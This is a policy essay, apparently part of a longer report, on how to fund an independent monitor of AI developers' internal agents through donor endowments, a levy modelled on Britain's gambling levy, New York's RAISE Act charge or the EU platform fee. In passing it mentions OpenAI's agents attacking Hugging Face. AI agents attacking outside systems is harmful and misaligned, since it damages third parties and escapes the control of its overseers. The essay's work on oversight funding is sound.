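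The OpenAI Foundation could presumably also use its control of OpenAI to get the company to let an outside monitor watch its internal agents, which money alone can't do. This would cost the foundation very little. It would probably do more for independent oversight than a billion-dollar grant, provided that somebody else paid for the monitor and chose its board.

The older donors also have ties to developers. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. They may have sold or donated those stakes since, so an overseer that wanted their money would need to ask whether they still hold them. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of money for the whole field depends on AI companies listing their shares. Even a safety organisation that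 has never owned shares in these companies may plan its growth around high share prices.

### Grantees with one dominant funder

An overseer that relies on one funder may avoid offending it even if the funder owns no AI shares. The hope of having a grant renewed could encourage leniency, just as the hope of future fees can at a rating agency. Coefficient is now so large that an organisation it turned down might struggle to replace the money.

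However, grantees do criticise developers. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and METR, which also depends on donations, has published criticism of Anthropic. A better test would be a case where a grantee published something that clearly damaged its own main donor, but that is harder to find.

Donors can also push an overseer towards flagging too much. People who give to AI safety mostly believe that AI is dangerous, and the head of Coefficient's AI grantmaking writes that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. A team that kept reporting that agents were behaving well might worry that its donors would lose interest. It could then prefer a version of the monitor that flags more, and developers could fairly complain when it blocked harmless work. Testers who count false alarms as well as missed violations would detect a bias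 in either direction.

The people who build the monitor may also have conflicts of interest. Coefficient thinks many employees of frontier AI companies could do more good by founding new projects, and it has started a programme to find and fund such founders. Building a monitor requires people who have worked at these companies, but many of them will own shares in their former employer. They should have to sell those shares before they work on a model that judges the company's agents.

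### How large an endowment would have to be

A donor could remove an organisation's fear of losing a grant by giving it an endowment at the start, which it would invest so that it could live on the returns. If the monitor's users pay to run it, the endowment has to cover only building and retraining. An organisation that spends 4% of its endowment each year needs an endowment of 25 times its yearly costs. In the middle case, that is $14.8 billion for retraining, or about $16 billion with the $1.3 billion for building the first model. The total is about 14% of what Anthropic's founders have pledged, valued at the listing price. In the low case, $2.2 billion would be enough.

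Permanent funding may be more than a monitor needs, since nobody knows what AI oversight will involve in 2050. A fund that lasted ten years would have to pay for the first model and nine retrainings. If its investments earn a return r above inflation, the amount it needs at the start is

cost of building + yearly retraining × (1 − (1 + r)^−9) ÷ r

At a 4% return, the middle case costs $1.3 billion + $590 million × 7.44, or about $5.7 billion, a little over a third of the cost of a permanent endowment.

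A donor who pays in full can't withdraw the money, and so can't stop a project that isn't working. ARIA could cancel its planned laboratory, but an endowed laboratory could keep retraining a failed design for ten years. The board would need a duty to close the project, or to pass the money to a better one, if outside tests showed that the monitor missed too much.

Once the board has sold Anthropic's shares, it shouldn't simply put the proceeds in an American index fund, because a large part of such a fund is in chip makers and other companies that depend on AI. It could exclude those companies and accept a somewhat lower return.

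The Italian audit reform suggests that the donor also shouldn't choose the board's later members. A donor could name the first board and let universities, courts or consumer organisations choose its successors.

Having several donors helps most when their interests differ. Seven Anthropic founders would all lose money if Anthropic's share price fell, so a mixture of Anthropic founders, the OpenAI Foundation and somebody who made a fortune outside AI would be better. The Anthropic founders and the OpenAI Foundation would each object if the monitor went easy on the other's company. Both might still be happy with a monitor that was lenient to everyone, so the outside donor would need enough votes to resist that.

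Existing gifts use few of these protections. Coefficient's largest grants last two or three years where it has stated a term, which reduces the pressure of renewal but doesn't remove it. But Coefficient has been adding donors, and in 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The OpenAI Foundation has an enormous endowment, but nearly all of it is in the company it controls. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund received its shares all at once, but it has no separate owner and almost no other investments. The founders' pledges have no protections yet, because the founders haven't decided where the money will go.

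The closest existing case is the Future of Life Institute, which received a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The coins were worth about $665 million at the quoted price, but the institute could not have sold that many at that price. A donor who promises a certain sum for a monitor should therefore count what the non-profit gets from selling the gift, and make up any shortfall.

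### Whether donors may decide how much risk is acceptable

Even a generous and well-diversified donor has no public mandate. Somebody has to set the guardrail's threshold, and the people who bear the risk didn't elect Anthropic's founders or Coefficient's staff. Gifts of shares also usually reduce the donor's taxes, so the public pays part of the cost without getting a say. Sataua reports that Dario Amodei has himself warned that concentrated wealth could "break society". Letting a few very rich people also set the limits on everyone else's exposure to AI would be an odd response.

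The main reply is that donors can act before governments do. Developers already set these thresholds privately, with less independence than a well-designed charity would have. If a legislature needs three years to fund a monitor and a donor needs three months, waiting for the legislature leaves developers in charge of the thresholds for an extra two years and nine months.

Donors could also pay for the monitor without choosing its threshold. At first, the monitor could report its estimates and block nothing. Its operator could publish how many actions a threshold of 0.1%, 1% or 5% would have stopped, and how much harmless work each would have interrupted. A legislature or regulator could then use these figures to choose a threshold.

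This would work only where developers or their customers agreed to connect the monitor, because a non-profit can't compel them. The donor's threshold might also become permanent if governments found it convenient to let someone else pay for the monitor and choose the threshold. To prevent this, the gift agreement could give a named public body the right to replace the threshold, and require the non-profit to apply the new one.

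## Britain's gambling levy: from voluntary donations to a compulsory charge

Until 2025, gambling companies in Great Britain donated money to research, prevent and treat gambling addiction, and were largely free to stop whenever they liked. The government then replaced their donations with a levy, a compulsory charge reserved for this work, and gave the companies no say in how public bodies spend the proceeds.

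### The voluntary system

Under the old rules, the industry's regulator, the Gambling Commission, required every operator to donate each year to at least one organisation working on research, education or treatment. Operators chose the amount, so even a very small donation could satisfy the rule.

Vixio's *UK Gambling Act Review* reports that the industry gave 0.1% of its profits through the charity GambleAware, while the largest operators separately gave 1% of their gross gambling yield. Gross gambling yield is what a company keeps from its customers' stakes after paying out winnings but before paying its own costs.

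Donations grew. They totalled about £6 million in 2013, according to LabourList's opinion piece *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026). By 2025, GamCare, the largest treatment charity, was receiving tens of millions by itself.

From 2018, GambleAware commissioned most of the research, prevention and treatment, according to SBC News (2026). This put a charity between the companies and the researchers, but a company that disliked GambleAware's choices could give less the next year.

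LabourList argues that bookmakers used their donations to resist reform. In its account, the money went largely to organisations that promoted "responsible gambling", which focuses on the gambler's behaviour and largely ignores addictive products. This kind of bias would be harder to detect than the invented pollution readings in Gujarat, because every study could be accurate. The public would still be misled if nobody had the money to study how companies design their games.

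Henrietta Bowden-Jones, a professor who advises NHS England on gambling harms, welcomed the levy because it would support "an independent evidence-based strategy, at last", as SBC News (2024) reported. Even GambleAware, the main recipient of the donations, wanted a levy to replace them. In the charity's response to the government's consultation, its chief executive, Zoë Osmond, said it had long called for a levy, and that one would bring clarity after "years of uncertainty". These complaints are about independence and security of funding, and they don't prove that a donor ever changed a finding. The trial evidence on who pays auditors is much stronger.

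The government agreed with both complaints. The gambling minister, Baroness Twycross, called the reliance on donations "no longer fit for purpose" and said the amount of money wasn't the only thing that mattered. *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) adds that every operator should pay its fair share.

### Who pays, and one operator's bill

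*The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* took effect on 6 April 2025. Parliament had granted the power to charge a compulsory levy in the Gambling Act 2005, but governments relied on donations for almost twenty years.

The levy is a percentage of the previous year's gross gambling yield, at rates listed in the government guidance *Statutory gambling levy*:

| Type of operator | Rate |
|---|---|
| Most online gambling, and gambling software | 1.1% |
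| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Racecourse bookmakers, bingo halls and arcades for adults | 0.2% |
| Family arcades, pool betting and gambling machine makers | 0.1% |

Society lotteries, which raise money for good causes, pay 0.1% of what remains after prizes and contributions to those causes. The National Lottery is exempt, and the Gambling Commission doesn't collect bills of £10 or less.

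Charging the levy on yield instead of profit makes it hard to avoid. An operator can't lower its bill by reporting higher costs, and it has to pay even if it makes a loss.

According to the Gambling Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy* (2025), the first bills used nine months of data, from July 2024 to March 2025, multiplied by one and one-third to represent a full year. Suppose an operator runs an online casino and a chain of betting shops, and some of its online customers live abroad:

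| | Yield over nine months | Scaled to a year | Rate | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online casino, customers in Great Britain | £60 million | £80 million | 1.1% | £880,000 |
| Betting shops | £15 million | £20 million | 0.5% | £100,000 |
| Online casino, customers abroad | £30 million | £40 million | 1.1% | £440,000, later cancelled |

The last row reflects a mistake the Gambling Commission made in September 2025, when it sent operators separate invoices for their income from abroad. It later decided that the regulations covered only customers physically in Great Britain, cancelled the invoices where no levy was due, and promised refunds by the end of February 2026.

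That leaves the operator owing £980,000. It had to pay in full before 1 October 2025. The Gambling Commission doesn't accept instalments and can revoke the licence of an operator that fails to pay. The operator's contribution rose almost tenfold if it had previously donated 0.1% of its British yield, but fell slightly if it had donated 1%, as the largest operators did. The levy therefore mainly raised payments from companies that had been giving little.

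In 2023 the government expected the levy to raise £90 million to £100 million a year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Levy on Gambling Operators* (2023), a copy of the ministerial statement. The first year brought in just under £120 million, about 0.9% of the industry's yield outside the National Lottery. Holders of online licences paid roughly 83% of it, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2025). Part of the difference between forecast and revenue comes from a change in the rates. Pulse Today reported that the government first proposed about 1% for online operators and 0.4% for casinos and betting shops. At those rates, the same gambling would have raised around £107 million.

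The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which is responsible for gambling policy, reports a much higher figure for the levy's first year, just over £239 million, in its *Annual report and accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026). That is about twice £120 million, perhaps because the accounts also include the levy on gambling between April 2025 and March 2026, for which the Gambling Commission didn't send invoices until September 2026. A second bill as large as the first would be plausible, since the whole market grew by 4.4% that year (Dawson, *Britain's gambling market grows to £17.46 billion in FY2026*, 2026).

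### From the operator to a research project

The Gambling Commission collects the money but doesn't choose most of the projects. It passes the money on in fixed shares of 20% for research, 30% for prevention and 50% for treatment. In 2023 the government had suggested 10% to 20% for research and 15% to 30% for prevention, so both ended up at the top of their ranges.

The research share of the sample operator's £980,000 is £196,000. The Gambling Commission keeps a small part of the research money for studies that help it regulate, and the rest goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, which is part of UKRI, is running an £18 million competition, described in UKRI's *Gambling harms research grants*. A project can cost up to £2 million over three years, and UKRI pays 80% of that, so the sample operator's research share would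 cover about an eighth of the largest possible grant. The operator can't tell which project it helped fund, and no researcher has a reason to please it.

The other shares work in a similar way. In England, the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the health department, makes the prevention grants, and NHS England commissions treatment. The Scottish and Welsh governments spend their own portions. According to SBC News (2025), a board of government departments and those two governments monitors progress, but the funding bodies decide how to spend the money. The government promised that the industry would have "no say" over this spending (quoted in *White Paper Series*, a commentary by the law firm Harris Hagan).

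Two further rules close loopholes. Charities that apply to OHID must agree not to take money directly from the industry after 1 April 2026, except from the National Lottery and social lotteries. Donations to charities don't reduce an operator's levy bill, so an operator can't redirect its payment to an organisation it prefers.

Companies can still lobby the government about the levy's rates and how the money is divided, and a formal review is due within five years. LabourList objects that DCMS, which oversees the system, cares more about the financial health of gambling companies than about their customers' health, and points out that the department opposed higher gambling taxes. However, DCMS's influence is limited because health bodies and a research funder make most of the grants.

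### Gaps and disputes in the first year

GambleAware closed on 31 March 2026, and the new prevention grants were due to begin the next day. OHID told applicants its decisions only 13 days before that, according to SBC News' *UK charity GLEN raises concerns over switch to government-backed bodies* (2026). A charity that lost its funding had less than two weeks to replace it or give its staff notice.

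DCMS saw the danger and hurriedly set up a transition fund. Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026) reports that the fund offered up to three months' money to charities that had relied on the old system and had failed to win a levy grant. They could apply until 30 April, when one of the three months had already passed. Nobody seems to have published how many services closed or how many patients lost help, so it is hard to tell how well the fund worked.

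Large charities were better placed to cope. GamCare held a £16 million buffer for the transition, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026). GamCare also won the largest prevention grant, of just over £4 million. LabourList complains that OHID accepted charities with healthy reserves from years of industry funding and rejected newer, independent ones for vague reasons. OHID's *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding* (2026) defends the process as fair and transparent, and says applicants had to review any materials they had produced with industry money.

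OHID has since widened the list. In April it provisionally awarded £25.4 million over two years to 33 organisations. The new total, from November, is £39.7 million across 40 organisations (Evans, 2026, *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*). The seven additions include Gamban and Chapter One (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*). Chapter One will get £3.06 million, slightly more than the second-largest April award. This partly answers the complaint about exclusion, though the new recipients waited seven months longer than the others.

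Other money has been slower to arrive. Glasgow learned only in August 2026 that it would get £3.44 million over three years (Evans, 2026, *Glasgow awarded levy grant to tackle gambling-related harms*). In Wales, voluntary groups' projects are due to start on 7 December 2026, more than eight months after GambleAware closed, according to WCVA's *Gambling Harms*. UKRI's £18 million competition closes on 8 December, so its projects almost certainly won't begin before 2027, well over a year after operators first paid the levy.

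It is therefore too early to say whether the levy has changed what researchers study or find. DCMS promised that its first annual report on the spending would come out in the summer of 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Gambling*, 2026), but it doesn't seem to have published one yet.

### Which parts would work for an oversight-only model

The separation of collection from spending would transfer to AI fairly easily. A tax office or regulator could collect the money by a fixed formula, and an arm's-length body could pay for the monitor without its funder choosing projects or approving results. A developer that disliked the monitor's findings couldn't reduce its payment. The ban on taking industry money would matter too, because a monitor's builder with secure public funding might still want consultancy fees from a developer.

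The levy's enforcement is harder to copy. Gambling companies need a licence to do business in Great Britain, so they can't refuse to pay and keep operating. A country that doesn't license AI developers would need some other penalty, as well as a law giving it the power to charge them. Britain already had that power over gambling companies, yet about two and a half years passed between the start of its consultation and the first prevention grants.

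A levy also only raises money, so an outside monitor would still need a separate legal right of access to developers' internal agents.

At about $1.34 to the pound, the gambling levy's £120 million a year is roughly $160 million, less than the $190 million that one training run of 10^26 operations would cost in the middle case. Paying the $1.3 billion to build the monitor would take eight years of the whole levy, which would then cover little more than a quarter of the yearly retraining. The research share alone, about $32 million a year, would be just enough to adapt an open-weight model.

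Grants are also easy to divide. If the levy raised 10% less than expected, UKRI could fund slightly fewer projects and the rest would continue. A monitor's operator with 10% less money might have to postpone its training run or train a smaller model. A government could prevent this by lending the operator the money upfront and using the levy to repay the loan, but taxpayers would bear the loss if the levy raised too little.

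That risk is much greater in AI because so few companies would pay. The Gambling Commission had 2,179 licensed operators in March 2025, according to *Proposed changes to Gambling Commission fees*. If the sample operator closed, the levy would lose 0.8% of its yield, and probably less once its customers moved to competitors that also pay. Suppose six AI developers pay a levy and the largest contributes 40%. If it left the country, the other five would have to pay two thirds more to make up the loss. Their sales might grow as they gained its customers, but perhaps not before the next retraining was due.

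Even if the largest developer stayed, a government that depended on it for 40% of the monitor's budget might hesitate to act on a damaging finding about that developer's agents. A reserve like GamCare's could partly address this. If the monitor's operator held a full year's retraining budget in reserve, $590 million in the middle case, it could lose its largest payer and have time to replace the money.

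## A compulsory levy on AI developers

New York will charge large AI developers for the cost of overseeing them from 1 January 2027. The charge resembles a fee that the European Union already collects from the biggest online platforms. Both raise far too little to train a frontier-scale monitor, but a 1% levy on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone would raise about $1 billion a year.

### New York's charge on large developers

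Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version the following March. A company has to pay under the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

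New York's Department of Financial Services will divide the costs of a new oversight office among these companies in "pro rata shares". The clause that creates the charge doesn't specify what the shares are in proportion to. The department could presumably use revenue, computing or the number of companies, since it has broad power to write the detailed rules. It also has long experience in charging companies for their own oversight. The department says it regulates more than 3,000 financial institutions and gets all its money from charges on the firms it regulates.

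The first bills should be small. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026. If it grew to 20 people at $250,000 each, it would cost $5 million a year, or less than $1 million for each of six developers. Building the middle-case monitor would cost 260 times as much.

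The enforcement rules are a more useful model. Few places license AI developers the way Britain licenses gambling companies, but New York has an alternative. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and the attorney general has set up a team to enforce the law.

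A developer that doesn't file faces a fine of $1,000 a day on top of what it owes. That comes to $365,000 a year, which is negligible for a company that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing. Compliance therefore depends on developers believing that New York would stop them from operating there.

The computing threshold is a bigger weakness. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, and a company that kept all its models there would owe New York nothing, however large its revenue.

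The charge may not survive either. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the law could be a prime target for the Trump administration, which has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

Even if it survives, the office can spend the money only on administering the act. The office will review reports of serious incidents and receive quarterly summaries of any assessments developers make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. New York's legislature would have to change the law before the office could charge developers for a monitoring model. But the law already requires developers to pay and to provide some information about their internal agents before they can operate, and an outside monitor would need stronger versions of both requirements.

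### The EU's fee on large platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them pay for this through an annual fee. The European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2025) puts the total for 2026 at €54.8 million, made up of €34.8 million for 270 staff, €19.5 million for outside experts, software and other expenses, and €0.5 million to cover a deficit from 2024.

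The Commission estimates its costs first and then divides them by number of users. Leaving out one further adjustment, the formula is

basic fee = total cost × the service's users ÷ the users of all supervised services

A cap then limits each company's bill to 0.05% of its worldwide net income, or profit, in the previous year. In this invented example, three companies with one service each have to cover €50 million, and the other two make up whatever one of them doesn't pay:

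| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the EU | 250 million | 150 million | 100 million |
| Basic fee | €25 million | €15 million | €10 million |
| Worldwide net income | €80 billion | €40 billion | Loss |
| Cap | €40 million | €20 million | €0 |
| Final bill | €31.25 million | €18.75 million | €0 |

Company C has a fifth of the users and pays nothing. The industry association CCIA (2023) objected to this kind of redistribution while the Commission was drafting the rules, arguing that services shouldn't have to make up what others don't pay because of the cap. According to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*, Meta and TikTok later made a similar complaint in court, arguing that the fee falls too heavily on profitable firms and exempts loss-making rivals with many users.

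On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on the two companies' 2023 fees, but on a narrower ground. The Commission had estimated users with data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and attached its method to each company's bill. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the court accepted that the Commission could use one method for all companies, because they count users differently and only their relative numbers matter for dividing the total bill. But it ruled that the Commission should have put the method in a delegated act, a type of regulation that requires the Commission to consult national experts and that the European Parliament or the member states can block.

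The companies still had to pay. The court found nothing wrong with the obligation itself, and it kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after its judgments become final (Court of Justice of the EU, *Digital Services Act*, press release, 2025). The Commission then appealed against both rulings (Brandstätter, *Meta, TikTok facing EU Commission appeal against supervisory fee court ruling*, 2025), so the 12 months can't begin until the appeals are over.

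The fees were small for companies this large. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024. Developers facing a levy of hundreds of millions of dollars would have far more reason to sue, so a legislature should put the method of measurement in the law itself and require companies to pay while they appeal.

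The EU's cap of 0.05% of profit would have to be dropped. Under that cap, developers would need combined profits of $1.2 trillion a year to cover the middle case's annual retraining cost of $590 million. The whole EU fee for 2026 is worth around $60 million to $65 million, about a tenth of that retraining cost.

OpenAI may soon have to pay the EU fee. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, according to EUbusiness' *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox will have to comply with stricter EU Internet standards* (2026), and the Digital Services Act requires a fee for every designated service. But if OpenAI made a loss in the year used to set the cap, its fee would be capped at zero.

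The designation also lets the Commission investigate how ChatGPT and related systems work, so in this case the power to charge a company comes with some access to its technology. The fee can also pay for the computing the Commission needs for supervision. The 2026 budget includes €11.6 million for databases, digital tools and IT systems. If all of that were spent on renting chips, it would buy about 7% of the GPU-hours for a training run of 10^26 operations. However, the Commission's job under this law is to supervise online services, which doesn't include monitoring the agents that work inside OpenAI.

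### Taxes proposed for other purposes

Several recent proposals would raise much more money from AI companies but spend it on something else. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has suggested a levy of 1% to 1.5% of revenue to support culture. That is about the rate needed to fund a monitor, as the arithmetic below shows, and Mistral would presumably have to pay the levy itself.

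In June 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* explains that the proceeds would go into a national wealth fund that would make yearly payments to Americans. Half of Anthropic was worth about $740 billion at its closing price on 23 November, enough to build the middle-case monitor more than 500 times.

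However, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government that owned half of every large developer couldn't stay neutral towards companies it also buys from, taxes and investigates. A monitor paid for by such a fund would have the same problem as one endowed with Anthropic shares. A cash levy avoids this problem.

Other proposals would tax the use of AI. A compute tax charges for computing power, and a token tax charges for the text that models process. Supporters mostly want to slow automation or to replace the income tax that governments would lose if machines took over people's jobs. These aims call for a high rate and a broad base, because a tax too small to change behaviour wouldn't slow automation. A levy for oversight needs to raise only a fixed sum, and it works best if developers pay it and otherwise carry on much as before.

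### What 1% of revenue would buy

Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), counted $100 billion of combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. A 1% levy on that revenue would take about 16 months to raise the cost of building the middle-case monitor. After that, it would cover retraining and leave about $410 million each year.

The next table spreads the cost of building a monitor and retraining it four times over five years. It leaves out running costs, which the monitor's users could pay.

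| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and four retrainings | $0.7 billion | $3.7 billion | $46 billion |
| Average per year | $140 million | $730 million | $9.2 billion |
| Levy on revenue of $100 billion | 0.14% | 0.73% | 9.2% |

If the levy also paid for running the middle-case monitor at one developer, the rate would rise to about 1.3%. The high case would need a rate that no legislature is likely to accept for this purpose.

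Annualised revenue overstates what a levy would collect at first. Companies usually calculate it by multiplying a recent month's sales by 12, whereas a levy would probably apply to sales over a whole year. If the two companies' sales had tripled steadily over the previous 12 months, they would have received about $61 billion, and a 1% levy on that would raise $610 million. The monitor's operator would need two years to collect the $1.3 billion if sales then stopped growing, and less time if they kept growing. Levies on Google, Meta and other developers would add to the total.

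A legislature could set the levy in two ways. Britain fixes the rate for its gambling companies and passes on the money it raises. New York and the EU start with the cost of oversight and divide it among the companies. Dividing a fixed cost suits a monitor better, because half a training run is useless. If one developer goes out of business, the others automatically make up the difference. If revenue doubles to $200 billion, the rate for the middle case falls to 0.37%, and the monitor's budget stays the same.

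It also means the government gets no extra money when developers sell more, which removes one reason to be lenient with them. But an operator that can pass on every cost has little reason to save money. The EU deals with this partly by publishing a breakdown of expected costs each June and adjusting the next bill for any surplus or deficit. Developers could reasonably ask for the same from a monitor, although they might be able to work out from a very detailed budget how much of their traffic it could afford to check.

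### Revenue, profit or computing

The levy base, the quantity on which the government charges the levy, determines which companies pay. Suppose four developers have to raise $600 million between them, roughly the cost of one yearly retraining in the middle case. Developers A and B sell only AI. C is a large technology company that makes most of its money from other products, and D gives its models away as open weights and sells a few related services. All the figures are invented.

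| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI | $50 billion | $30 billion | $18 billion | $2 billion |
| Profit of the whole company | Loss | $5 billion | $95 billion | $0 |
| Share of the four developers' computing | 35% | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| **Bill if the base is revenue** | $300 million | $180 million | $108 million | $12 million |
| **Bill if the base is profit** | $0 | $30 million | $570 million | $0 |
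| **Bill if the base is computing** | $210 million | $150 million | $180 million | $60 million |

Profit is the worst base of the three. A has the most customers and uses the most computing, but it pays nothing because it spends its income on growth. C pays 95% of the bill, mostly out of profits that have nothing to do with AI. Counting only C's profit from AI wouldn't help much, since C could choose how to divide the cost of its data centres between AI and everything else. The same problem came up in the EU's consultation on its platform fee in early 2023. According to a summary by the European Parliament, most of the 11 responses dealt with a few topics, one of which was whether a company's profit, or possibly its whole group's, was a suitable measure.

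Revenue is steadier than profit and harder to hide, but it can be difficult to decide which revenue comes from AI. If C builds a model into its search engine and sells more advertising as a result, somebody has to decide how much of the extra income counts. Sanders's bill would force large companies to split off their AI businesses, which is a drastic way to separate the accounts. A less drastic way is to count all sales of access to models and add a fixed share of the revenue from products that rely on them. Companies would argue about the share, but probably less than they would about profit.

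Revenue also misses a model that a developer uses only internally, whereas a levy on computing would charge for it from the first day.

Computing is harder to measure, though. The Commission could buy estimates of user numbers from outside firms for its platform fee. Outsiders have been much less successful at estimating training runs, and Nesov had to cut his figures for Anthropic after Kaplan's disclosure. A government would have to rely on the developers' records or inspect the records of the data centres they use.

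Whoever sets the levy would also have to decide which computing to count. If six developers each did one run of 10^26 operations a year and only those runs counted, raising $600 million would add $1.43 to the price of each GPU-hour, about half the October rental price. Developers would then have a strong reason to make their final runs smaller and do more of the work in other ways. If the levy instead covered all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on computing, and OpenAI spent about as much as Anthropic, the charge would be under 1% of that spending.

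A levy on computing is hard on small developers too. D would pay $60 million, or 3% of its revenue, while A would pay about 0.4%. This might be fair if D's models are as dangerous as A's, but it could drive out of the market a company whose models others are adapting into cheap monitors.

Revenue from AI is probably the best main base for the levy, with a minimum charge for any developer that uses a lot of computing power, even if it sells nothing. The threshold for the minimum charge shouldn't be a fixed number like New York's, because developers can do more every year with the same number of operations. Sanders's bill would sensibly have the commerce secretary adjust its computing threshold annually.

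### Relocation, foreign rivals and higher prices

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes any tax on AI computing. Its *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that a tax would slow productivity growth and push investment abroad. It also argues that AI isn't shrinking the tax base and is unlikely to cause mass unemployment.

The last two points are about taxes meant to replace lost income from work. ITIF calculates that when workers receive about 57% of national income, their share would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. That share has fallen by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. ITIF also estimates that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. AI has improved so quickly that neither the past trend nor the job estimate is a safe guide to the next decade, but a levy for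 oversight would be just as useful if nobody lost a job.

ITIF's point about investment is a good argument against taxing computing where it takes place. Developers already look abroad for data centre sites, and ITIF mentions Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. A developer could avoid an American compute tax by training its next model in one of these countries and selling it to the same American customers.

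A developer couldn't avoid a levy on sales by moving. It would have to give up its customers in the place that imposes the levy, and few companies would abandon a large market to save about 1% of what they earn in it. Britain similarly charges gambling companies on what they keep from customers in Great Britain, and New York's law covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state.

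That reply works only for a large market. Suppose a country accounts for 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales, or $5 billion a year. To pay for the middle case by itself, it would have to take nearly 15% of those sales, and the developers might well leave or raise their prices sharply. It could afford the low case with a levy of about 3%, or an adapted open-weight model with a levy of 1% or less. Only the United States, the EU or a group of countries could pay for a frontier-scale monitor with a levy that companies would hardly notice.

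Foreign developers are easy to include if they sell to local customers. TikTok has to pay the EU fee even though its parent company is Chinese. Open-weight models are harder to cover, because a cloud company can download one and sell access to it without paying the developer. New York doesn't charge companies that only host models developed by others, so nobody would pay for this use. A levy on sales could include the host's revenue from frontier models, but it would still miss a business that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

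This gap would give open-weight models a small price advantage. Customers already choose between models whose prices differ by far more than 1%, so the levy is unlikely to change many decisions. The gap matters more for safety, because agents running on downloaded models could cause harm without anyone having paid towards overseeing them.

Developers would probably pass much of the levy on to their customers. A 1% levy would add at most 20 cents to a $20 monthly subscription, and a business that spends $10 million a year on agents would pay up to $100,000 more. ITIF worries that higher costs will discourage smaller firms from using AI, and that a compute tax would also hit uses such as weather forecasting and fraud detection. But by Cottier's estimate, the price of running a model of a given ability has been falling at least ninefold a year, which would cancel out a 1% increase in about two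 days. Charging only frontier developers would spare a weather service that trains its own small model.

It is reasonable for customers to pay something anyway, since much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on other people.

### Keeping payers and treasuries away from the money

Companies that pay hundreds of millions of dollars will want some influence over how the monitor works. Under a levy they can't stop paying, but they can still sue, as Meta and TikTok did, or lobby for a lower rate. They may also ask for seats on the monitor's board, arguing that those who pay should be able to check for waste.

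An audit would address concerns about how the levy is spent without giving developers a vote. CCIA asked the Commission in 2023 to provide information about its spending, which is a fair request from companies that have to pay for it. The law could give payers the right to see audited accounts and challenge their own bills. It could leave all other decisions, including which agents the monitor checks and where it sets the threshold, to an arm's-length body like the one Britain uses for gambling research.

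Lobbying over the rate is harder to prevent. If a legislature had to approve the levy every year, developers could respond to an embarrassing finding by campaigning for a cut. Setting the budget for five years at a time would help, since that would cover a first model and four retrainings. The monitor's operator would also need permission to ask for more money if the price of chips rose.

The government might also divert the money to something else. A levy that raises $1 billion a year for a purpose few voters have heard of would tempt a finance minister during a recession. The EU reduces this risk by treating its platform fee as assigned revenue, which means the money goes to the budget line for supervising large platforms. The fee also covers only estimated costs, so there should be little left over to divert.

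A monitor's operator could be better protected still if the law made developers pay it directly, so that the money never entered the general budget. A later government could change that law, but only openly. New York's department shows that a public body can run entirely on such charges, although it both collects the money and regulates the companies that pay. A monitor would be better off if, as in Britain, one body collected the money and another spent it.

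### A tax credit for developers' own research

A government can also pay developers to do more safety work themselves. In 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a tax credit for this. Its *AI Security Tax Incentive* would let a developer subtract 25% of its qualifying spending on security and safety research from its tax bill. To qualify, the developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (with some exceptions for security) and keep a public policy on how it manages risk. The credit would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

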